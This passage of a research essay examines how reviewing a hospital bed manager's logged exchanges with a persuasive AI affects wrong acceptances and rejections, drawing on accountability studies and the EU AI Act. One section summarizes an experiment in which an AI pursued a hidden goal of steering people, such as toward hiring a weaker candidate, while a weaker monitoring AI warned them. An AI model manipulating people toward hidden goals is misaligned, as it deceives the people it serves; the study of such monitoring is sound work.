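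Pennington and Schlenker (1999), in *Accountability for consequential decisions*, found a deeper effect when people thought the decision was real. College students believed they were judging an actual cheating case for a student honor court. They recommended harsher punishment when they expected to explain their decision to a court official than when they expected to meet the accused student or nobody. In another experiment, participants also recommended harsher punishment when they expected to meet the professor who had made the accusation than when they expected to meet the student.

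These differences remained even when students learned, before writing down their decision, that the meeting had been cancelled. The students no longer had anyone to please, so Pennington and Schlenker concluded that expecting an audience had changed how the students saw the case. Rom and Conway's participants may have kept their private views because they only had to imagine an audience, whereas the honor-court students had weighed the case while expecting a real one.

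Suppose the AI proposes moving a recovering patient to a less comfortable ward so that two sicker patients can be treated sooner. The manager may think this is right but refuse because refusing looks caring. If the AI's argument is sound, that is a wrong rejection. A review committee known for valuing efficiency could instead lead the manager to accept an unsound argument, which would be a wrong acceptance. If only the manager's public answer has changed, an anonymous survey might reveal what the manager really thinks. The survey would not help if expecting a review had already changed the manager's view of the case, as it seems to have done for the honor-court students.

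The registration rule is less predictable because either decision can make a good impression. Changing the rule looks kind to patients without a family doctor, and keeping it looks impartial. A manager who wants to appear both kind and impartial needs to explain the decision well.

### Whether review could increase the AI's influence

Rom and Conway's last study suggests that people who have made a decision that looks cold or incompetent can improve that impression by how they present it. A persuasive AI can supply such a presentation, so expecting a review might make the manager more likely to accept the AI's arguments.

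A manager who expects a committee to review the log might accept more of the AI's proposals, including unsound ones. The manager needs reasons that other people will accept, and the log already contains several that the AI gave for its own proposal. The manager can accept the proposal by endorsing those reasons, but has to write a rebuttal to refuse it.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
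| People who expect to justify a choice prefer options that are easy to justify. | Good. Simonson's experiments on consumer choice support it. |
| AI arguments can change people's moral judgments. | Moderate. Tamura and colleagues found many reversals but had no comparison group. |
| People who expect a review borrow the AI's reasons to justify themselves. | No direct evidence. |
| Reviewers accept those reasons. | Mixed. An AI's support made doctors' nonstandard decisions look more reasonable to some groups in Tacconelli and colleagues' study, but Ozer and colleagues found no such protection for judges. |
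| Expecting a review therefore makes people accept more of the AI's arguments. | Untested for arguments. Almog found the opposite for simple recommendations. |

Almog's finding that freelancers switched to the AI's answer less often when a reviewer could see it is the strongest evidence against the conclusion. But the AI gave them no reasons, so a worker who switched could tell the reviewer little except that they had deferred to a machine. The bed manager could say that the AI had pointed out a real unfairness, which sounds more like being open to evidence than giving in.

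However, it isn't clear that reasons make this much difference. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, people followed an AI's moral recommendations about as often when it gave reasons as when it didn't. Haduong and Smith's experiment fits the argument better, since the threat of losing money made workers worse at resisting wrong advice that came with ChatGPT's explanation. But the experiment tested the effect of that threat, not of later review.

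A committee that opens the log reads the AI's arguments as well as the manager's decision, so the same arguments could persuade the committee too. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of manipulative AI messages spread to people who read other participants' accounts of their decisions. The evidence is weak because the study's measure of influence comes from the internal weights of a statistical model, not from a count of changed decisions. If the effect is real, a committee could approve a bad decision for the same reasons the manager made it.

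The argument also assumes that reasons for refusing are harder to find. But the manager could ask another AI system for the case against the change and get an equally polished rebuttal within seconds. If the committee is known to like the registration rule, keeping it is easy to defend whatever the AI has written. Review is therefore most likely to increase the AI's influence when the manager doesn't know the committee's views and has not yet taken a side. Lerner and Tetlock expect accountability to produce the most careful thinking under the same conditions. A manager who expects objections from all sides may value an AI that can answer every one.

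Such an effect could sometimes help. A manager who agrees with a sound proposal but fears blame for changing the rule might accept it, rather than wrongly reject it, once the AI has provided a convincing public justification. But if the manager accepts more of everything the AI argues for, they will also accept more unsound proposals.

### Measuring both errors

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) shows how an experiment can measure both errors when an AI argues. Each of the 120 participants did four role-plays with an AI: choosing a job candidate, giving a coding assistant access to files, picking a business strategy and investing money. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. In the other two, it tried to help.

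Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and privately warned them when it detected manipulation. The warden could not block anything, and it was a weaker model than the one it watched. The warden reduced the dishonest AI's success rate from 65.4% to 30.4%. It also made people less willing to follow good advice, lowering the honest AI's success rate by 8.6 percentage points.

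Unless people had almost always followed the honest AI to begin with, such an uneven change means that they became better at telling the two apart, and did not just become more suspicious. Whether the warden is worth having still depends on how often the AI is dishonest. If q is the share of conversations in which it is, and both errors do equal harm, the warden helps on balance when

35.0q > 8.6(1 − q),

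which holds when q is above about 0.20. If fewer than one conversation in five involves a dishonest AI, the warnings would cause more errors than they prevented. A hospital that feared manipulation much more than missed improvements could reasonably use a warden at lower rates than this.

Results also varied by task. The warden reduced the dishonest AI's success by 45 points in the investment task but by only 19 in hiring, where the reduction was not significant. In hiring, the warden too often mistook an honest discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. When people refused the honest coding assistant access to a folder, they usually offered a narrower alternative, such as uploading particular files, so rejecting some of the good advice may have done them little harm.

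A warden tells people during the conversation that something may be wrong, and often what it is. The prospect of a later review only gives them a reason to look for problems, so we can't predict the effect of an ethics committee's log from the size of the warden's effect.

A search of research papers posted online since June 2025 found no experiment in which people were told that someone would review their exchange with a persuasive AI. The evidence on whether such a review improves judgment therefore comes from related fields, in studies where people either were accountable but had no AI arguing with them, or had one but did not expect to justify their response.

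An experiment could fill this gap by combining the two designs. Participants would discuss decisions with an AI that sometimes argued for the better option and sometimes for the worse one, and half would know in advance that a reviewer would read the conversation. If expecting review improves reasoning, those participants should accept fewer unsound arguments and at least as many sound ones. If it only makes them cautious, they should accept fewer of both. If people who must justify themselves find the AI's ready-made reasons appealing, they should accept more of both.

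Moral questions would be harder to include because researchers can't look up the right answer. They could instead plant a definite flaw in some of the arguments, such as a false claim about who a rule affects or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the principle the AI states. A participant who accepts a flawed argument has made a mistake in reasoning, even if the conclusion is right.

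## How the design of the record and the review changes its effect

The hospital can decide what the ethics committee judges, when the bed manager has to take a position, who does the reviewing and what happens after a mistake, though it can't control how the manager reacts to being reviewed. Each choice changes which errors the manager is likely to make, and most of these choices have drawbacks.

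### Judging the reasoning or the result

Reviewers can judge how a person reached a decision (process accountability) or how the decision turned out (outcome accountability). Researchers have generally recommended judging the process, partly because of an experiment that Siegel-Jacobs and Yates published in 1996. According to *What I do or how I do it* (2021), participants chose jurors for a fictional court case. Those who expected to justify their method used more of the information about the candidates, but this made their choices more accurate only when the information was relevant. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player, because people are told to succeed without being told how.

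Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that such results apply to ordinary workplaces. In most of the experiments, participants who were held accountable for their process didn't know which process the evaluator preferred, so they needed one that almost anyone would accept. Employees usually know what their evaluator wants and can follow the approved steps. If the committee's form has boxes for "fairness considered" and "data checked", the bed manager can tick both without thinking much about fairness or checking the data closely.

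The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Participants who answered for their process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggested that the researchers valued their views. Many of those who answered for their results were offered only the chance of a bonus. Patil and colleagues think this difference could explain some of the benefit. If so, a hospital could gain something with little effort by asking managers to help the committee understand their decisions instead of ordering them to justify themselves, although researchers haven't established how much such wording matters.

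*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of accountability over a much longer period. For ten months, 1,850 people forecast events such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They all received the same training, and the researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning or both equally. Half of the reasoning score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often. For the other half, about 11 other trained forecasters rated each written explanation without seeing the writer's name or forecast.

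The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast and how often reading an explanation led a rater to change their own forecast. The Brier score measures squared error and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.330 | 10.6% |
| Both equally | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |

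The group held accountable for accuracy did best. On a question with two possible answers, a score of 0.277 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 63%, and 0.330 to about 59%. Individual forecasters in the two groups did equally well on early questions, and the difference appeared on later ones. Chang and colleagues had expected this, because people held accountable for results are free to drop a method that isn't working.

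More frequent feedback may explain part of the gap. The accuracy group received a new score about three times a month, and the reasoning group once a month. More of the reasoning group also dropped out (22% compared with 14%, among those who worked alone). A group with no accountability did much worse than any other, at 0.411, but the researchers recruited it separately and gave it no feedback.

Forecasters who were held accountable for their reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations. But when raters changed their forecasts, they gained about the same accuracy whichever group had written the explanation. A committee that judges managers on their reasoning may therefore get more convincing rationales without getting better decisions.

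The type of task matters too. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgment when each piece of information counted separately, but not when the pieces had to be read in combination. The bed decision is closer to the second kind of task, since the fairness of using onset times depends on how reliable they are.

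### Decisions without a result

The moral part of the bed decision has no definite answer, unlike the forecasters' 137 questions. A committee that tries to judge that part by its outcome can only ask whether it agrees with the manager, which gives the manager an incentive to conform to the committee's views.

Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody can check a forecast about a policy that was never adopted. If the manager rejects the AI's rule, there will be no waiting times under that rule to review. Reviewing outcomes can therefore expose wrong acceptances but hardly any wrong rejections, so a manager who wants to avoid being found wrong has a reason to refuse.

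*What I do or how I do it* found some evidence of this caution in surveys of 361 and 438 employees and a laboratory experiment with 211 participants. Outcome accountability made people less inclined to explore new ways of working, and process accountability made them more inclined. This seems to conflict with the forecasting tournament, where outcome accountability apparently helped people adapt. But a forecaster who tried a new method risked a few bad scores and found out within weeks whether it worked, while a manager who tries a new bed rule may not get a second attempt.

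The hospital could combine the two approaches by reviewing results for the factual claims and reasoning for the moral ones. A manager who accepts the AI's rule might write down a prediction, such as an 80% chance that average waits for patients without a family doctor will fall within three months. The committee could score such predictions as the tournament did. A manager who refuses the rule would also need to make a prediction, for example about what a review of last year's admissions will show. This would mean extra work and some gaming. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who earned bonuses for steady growth by changing the dates of shipments, and they warn that analysts could raise their accuracy scores by making easy predictions.

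For the moral part, a reviewer can test whether the stated reasons govern the manager's decisions. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes that the record of every important choice should state what would have reversed it. The bed manager might write, "I would have refused if this rule put patients who arrive unconscious at a disadvantage." The committee can then check whether the rule does that. It can also give a second reader the record, change one detail of the case, and see whether the reader can predict what the manager would do.

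Lumbroso argues that without such a condition, an outsider can't distinguish a considered decision from a rubber stamp. The supporting examples, mostly from Lumbroso's own software projects, are meant as illustrations, not controlled evidence. A manager could also invent a condition or have an AI system write one, but an invented condition can fail a check, whereas a rationale such as "on balance, fairness matters more" gives the committee nothing to check.

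### Keeping the result from the reviewer

Even a committee that means to judge the reasoning may end up judging the result. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey gave students descriptions of other people's decisions. In one, a doctor operated on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. Students rated the doctor's decision higher when the man survived than when he died, although they knew that the doctor had the same information in both cases. They did this even though they said, when asked, that the outcome should not affect their ratings.

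If a reviewer doesn't know what the doctor knew, a patient's death is some evidence that the doctor missed something. Baron and Hershey removed this reason to consider the outcome by giving the students all the information the doctor had.

Suppose accepting a sound argument shortens waits 70% of the time, and accepting an unsound one shortens them 40% of the time by luck. A committee that looks only at waiting times would then criticize 30% of the manager's correct acceptances and approve 40% of the wrong ones. A manager who sees colleagues criticized for good decisions will learn that accepting is risky, but little about which arguments to accept.

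The persuasion record makes a remedy possible because it preserves what the manager knew at the time. The committee could read the exchange up to the decision, grade the reasoning, and only then learn what happened, although in a small hospital they may already know. Someone outside the committee would have to select the cases and remove any later entries. The selection should include decisions that turned out well, because reviewers who see only cases that ended in complaints will guess the outcome.

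### Deciding before reading the AI's argument

People who form their own view first may be less likely to follow a machine's mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested this with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in three-quarters of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others used a "cognitive forcing" design, which interrupts quick acceptance. They either made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click to see it.

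| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |

Forcing people to think made them accept fewer wrong suggestions, but overall performance barely changed. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that when it was right, correct choices fell from about 72% to 67%. That is a rough estimate, but the loss is much smaller than the 16-point fall in following bad suggestions, so participants seem to have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply having to wait.

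Newer tests are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. It also reports that nobody seems to have tested such designs as a defence against manipulation in a long conversation with an AI, the situation closest to the bed manager's.

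Writing an answer first can also fail when people simply add the AI's answer to their own. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 people prepare answers to customer questions with help from a language model that sometimes made things up. Participants often kept their own correct answer and added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. A manager who did this would record the case for both the old rule and the new one, with no sign of having chosen between them.

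A first judgment also affects how people respond to the advice that follows. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) summarizes research in which people often discounted advice that was far from their first estimate. According to *What's the Difference?* (2026), advice that agrees with a first judgment makes people more confident even when it barely changes their answer. Still, in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, participants who had made an initial assessment moved about halfway towards the AI's on average.

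Participants in that research did not have to defend their first answer to a reviewer, but a manager whose exchange with the AI is recorded does. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants thought in simpler terms once they had committed to a view. Making the manager log a view before reading the AI's argument may therefore reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections.

### A private first judgment

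One possible solution is to let the manager record a first judgment that the committee will never see. The screen could ask which way the manager leans and what evidence would settle the matter, then delete the answer when the AI's argument appears. This might help, since in the 1989 study taking a stand didn't narrow the thinking of participants who answered to nobody. It would also keep the committee from seeing whether the manager had switched, which may matter because Almog's freelancers used the AI's correct advice less when the reviewer could tell that they had switched.

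The note should allow the manager to be undecided. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when no money was at stake, people withheld judgment on 35% of questions without AI advice, but on only about 1% when they could not avoid seeing it. A manager who hasn't yet read the argument can more easily admit uncertainty, and after doing so has no earlier view to defend.

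No experiment appears to have tested whether making a private judgment first helps people who will be held accountable. Studies of AI advice usually ask people for a prediction, show them the advice and then ask for a final decision, as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains. But a test would have to compare accountable people who make no first judgment with others who make a private one and others who make a recorded one. The advertising study *Do the Right Thing* came close because it began with a private judgment, but it had no comparison group that skipped that step.

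Deleting the note prevents the committee from seeing whether the AI changed the manager's mind. The hospital could instead store first judgments without names and give the committee only totals, such as how often managers changed their minds to agree with the AI. The totals would show if the AI was persuading managers in nearly every disagreement. But this would help the managers only if they trusted the hospital not to trace the notes back to them, and they may not if they know that everything else on the screen is logged.

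### Choosing reviewers

According to the social contingency model, people think most self-critically when they don't know what their audience believes. A committee can easily keep its views unknown at first, but this becomes hard over fifty reviews. Researchers know little about the effect of repeated reviews because, as Chang and colleagues note, most accountability experiments consist of a single session.

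Rotating reviewers would help only if they disagreed with one another. Suppose the hospital draws three reviewers at random from a pool of 12, ten of whom favor the registration rule. The manager can't predict which three will read the exchange, but the chance that most of them will favor the rule is about 95%. If the pool were evenly split, the chance would be 50%. Rotating senior doctors from the same department changes very little besides who is on the panel.

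Mixed panels also improve the review. Tetlock and Mellers warn that peer reviewers can miss errors because their outlooks are too similar. A nurse, a lawyer and a patient who has no family doctor are more likely to notice different weaknesses in a rationale. But a manager who knows that the panel is divided may write a rationale bland enough to suit everyone, or propose a compromise that neither side supports. Reviewers from outside the hospital would be harder for managers to predict, though managers may not respect people who have never run a ward.

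The committee could limit what its past decisions reveal by commenting only on managers' reasoning. For example, it might publish a finding that a manager had overlooked the admissions data, without saying whether it would have kept the rule. When a policy is settled, managers need to know what the hospital wants, and the hospital should tell them. The case for withholding the committee's view is strongest on questions that the hospital has not yet answered and wants its managers to think through.

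The forecasting tournament shows how rigorous a determined organisation can make its review. Many raters scored each explanation, none of them competed with the writers, and the researchers adjusted the scores for raters who were unusually harsh or lenient. A hospital would need about 90 hours of reading to review 50 exchanges if 11 readers each spent ten minutes on every exchange. It would also find it harder to hide the conclusion from readers. A reader can judge an explanation of a missile forecast without seeing the percentage, but few managers can explain a bed decision without revealing what they decided.

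### Learning from close calls

The bed manager might almost approve a bad rule and notice the flaw just in time. This is a chance to learn from a mistake that harmed nobody. *Lessons We Don't Learn*, by Morris and Moore, suggests that accountability can hinder this learning. They studied what pilots learned from near accidents, and expected pilots to learn most when they thought about how they could have done better, as in "if I had checked the altitude sooner, we would never have come that close".

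In one study, Morris and Moore analysed reports that experienced pilots had written after dangerous incidents. In the other, college students flew a simulator under different kinds of accountability. Both studies supported the prediction that people who answer to superiors in an organisation learn less because they have fewer of these self-critical thoughts. Other differences between the pilots could explain the first result, and the students in the second study were not professionals, but each study partly makes up for the other's weakness.

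People whose decisions are reviewed may make excuses instead of learning from their mistakes. In *'I couldn't have known'*, Markman and Tetlock (2000) made some participants accountable for an investment that failed for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Those participants were especially likely to say that they couldn't have known and to deny responsibility. Their excuse was true, but a bed manager who gets into the habit of using it may also do so when the flaw was visible in the AI's argument.

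The effect may also depend on whether people answer for their decision process or only for results. In *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals*, Markman and Tetlock found a larger difference between reactions to a clear win and a narrow one when people were accountable for their process than when they were accountable only for results. If a committee cares only about results, a narrow win counts as a success, and the manager it reviews has little reason to dwell on it.

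Aviation deals with this problem by separating learning from discipline. Pilots, controllers and mechanics can voluntarily report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA removes identifying details and has no power to punish anyone. The regulator cannot use the reports against the people who file them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. NASA has collected more than 1.9 million reports since 1976 and publishes lessons from them in a monthly newsletter.

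A hospital could set up a similar channel, run by someone outside the ethics committee. The manager could describe how the AI's argument had nearly succeeded, and other managers could learn to recognize the same flaw. But Morris and Moore found that accountability affected even pilots' confidential reports to NASA, so confidentiality alone may not make people as self-critical as they would be without a supervisor. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people stayed silent.

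Confidentiality is harder to promise when AI persuasion is recorded, because the exchange is already in the log under the manager's name, whereas a pilot's near miss may leave little trace. The hospital would have to promise that the committee will never open the matching record because of a confidential report, and keep that promise even when the case is embarrassing.

Reviewers can also learn the wrong lesson. Morris, Moore and Sim (1999), in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, found that many participants who had imagined how an accident could have gone differently chose remedies aimed at human error, even where such remedies were not otherwise appealing. A committee that asks what the manager should have done will tend to recommend more training for managers, and may never ask why the AI left the weakness in its data until the last page.

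### How many exchanges to review, and which

A committee can't read every exchange, but it may not need to. If the bed manager has 100 exchanges a year and the committee reads a random 2% of all exchanges, it has about an 87% chance of reading at least one of the manager's. Each exchange still has only a 2% chance of being read, so the manager may not think about the committee during a given conversation.

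In the closest experimental test of random checks, Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify randomly chosen judgments didn't improve accuracy. But participants had to justify only 20 of their 250 judgments, and they risked no reprimand. They also learned the right answer after every judgment, so accountability may have had little left to improve.

Announcing a review isn't enough either. In *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, 3,266 managers at a company rated 17,149 employees. A message about accountability did not narrow the rating gaps between white and minority employees. Similar wording did change decisions in an online experiment, and the researchers found no sign that the managers had been inattentive. Managers may have learned to discount such messages when nothing follows them. If so, a hospital would do better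 to review a few exchanges and discuss them with the manager than to put a warning on every screen.

Which exchanges a committee reviews may matter more than how many it reviews. The table uses the three invented bed managers from the first section, who each faced 50 sound and 50 unsound arguments. It shows how many errors a committee could expect to find if it read ten of a manager's acceptances and ten of that manager's rejections, assuming it recognizes every error.

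| Bed manager | Errors in ten acceptances | Errors in ten rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no review | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Expects review, becomes stricter | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Expects review, reasons better | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Reading rejections lets a committee clearly distinguish a stricter manager from one who reasons better, which it could not do from acceptances alone. It also gives managers less to gain from refusing, because they expect that they might have to explain a refusal. Patients' complaints already reveal some wrong acceptances, so a committee that wants to put equal pressure on both kinds of error should probably read more rejections than acceptances.

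Reviewing a random sample takes time away from the cases people complain about, and a complaint usually seems more urgent than a rule that stayed the same. The sample also covers only what managers put in the log, so the committee would miss any decision a manager had really made over the phone.

### What European law requires

Some of the duties that the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk AI systems overlap with parts of this design. Article 12 requires automatic logging, and both providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system, such as the hospital) must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires the provider to design a system that people can oversee effectively, and to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to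 people with the necessary competence.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. An AI that ranks emergency patients for beds could fall into the first group, but one that only argues with the manager about the rule might not count as high-risk.

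The required logs would capture persuasion only incidentally, because their purpose is to help people trace risks and monitor how the system works. A log of times, inputs and outputs could be enough for that. If the AI's output is a written argument, the log may contain it, but the manager's reply and reasons could be missing, since Article 12 doesn't require them. Keeping the logs for six months may also be too short, because the harm from a bad decision, especially a refusal, could go unnoticed for longer.

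The Act also leaves the hardest design choices to the hospital. Laux and Ruschemeier note that automation bias depends partly on people's motivation and the organisation they work in, yet the duty to make overseers aware of it falls on the provider. They add that a violation would be hard to prove, because many oversight decisions have no known correct answer against which to measure the bias. The moral part of the bed decision also has no known correct answer.

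The Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, so it warns overseers about trusting an AI too much but not about dismissing it too readily. A hospital could satisfy both articles by training its managers to resist the AI and logging every exchange, even if it never reviewed the sound arguments they rejected.
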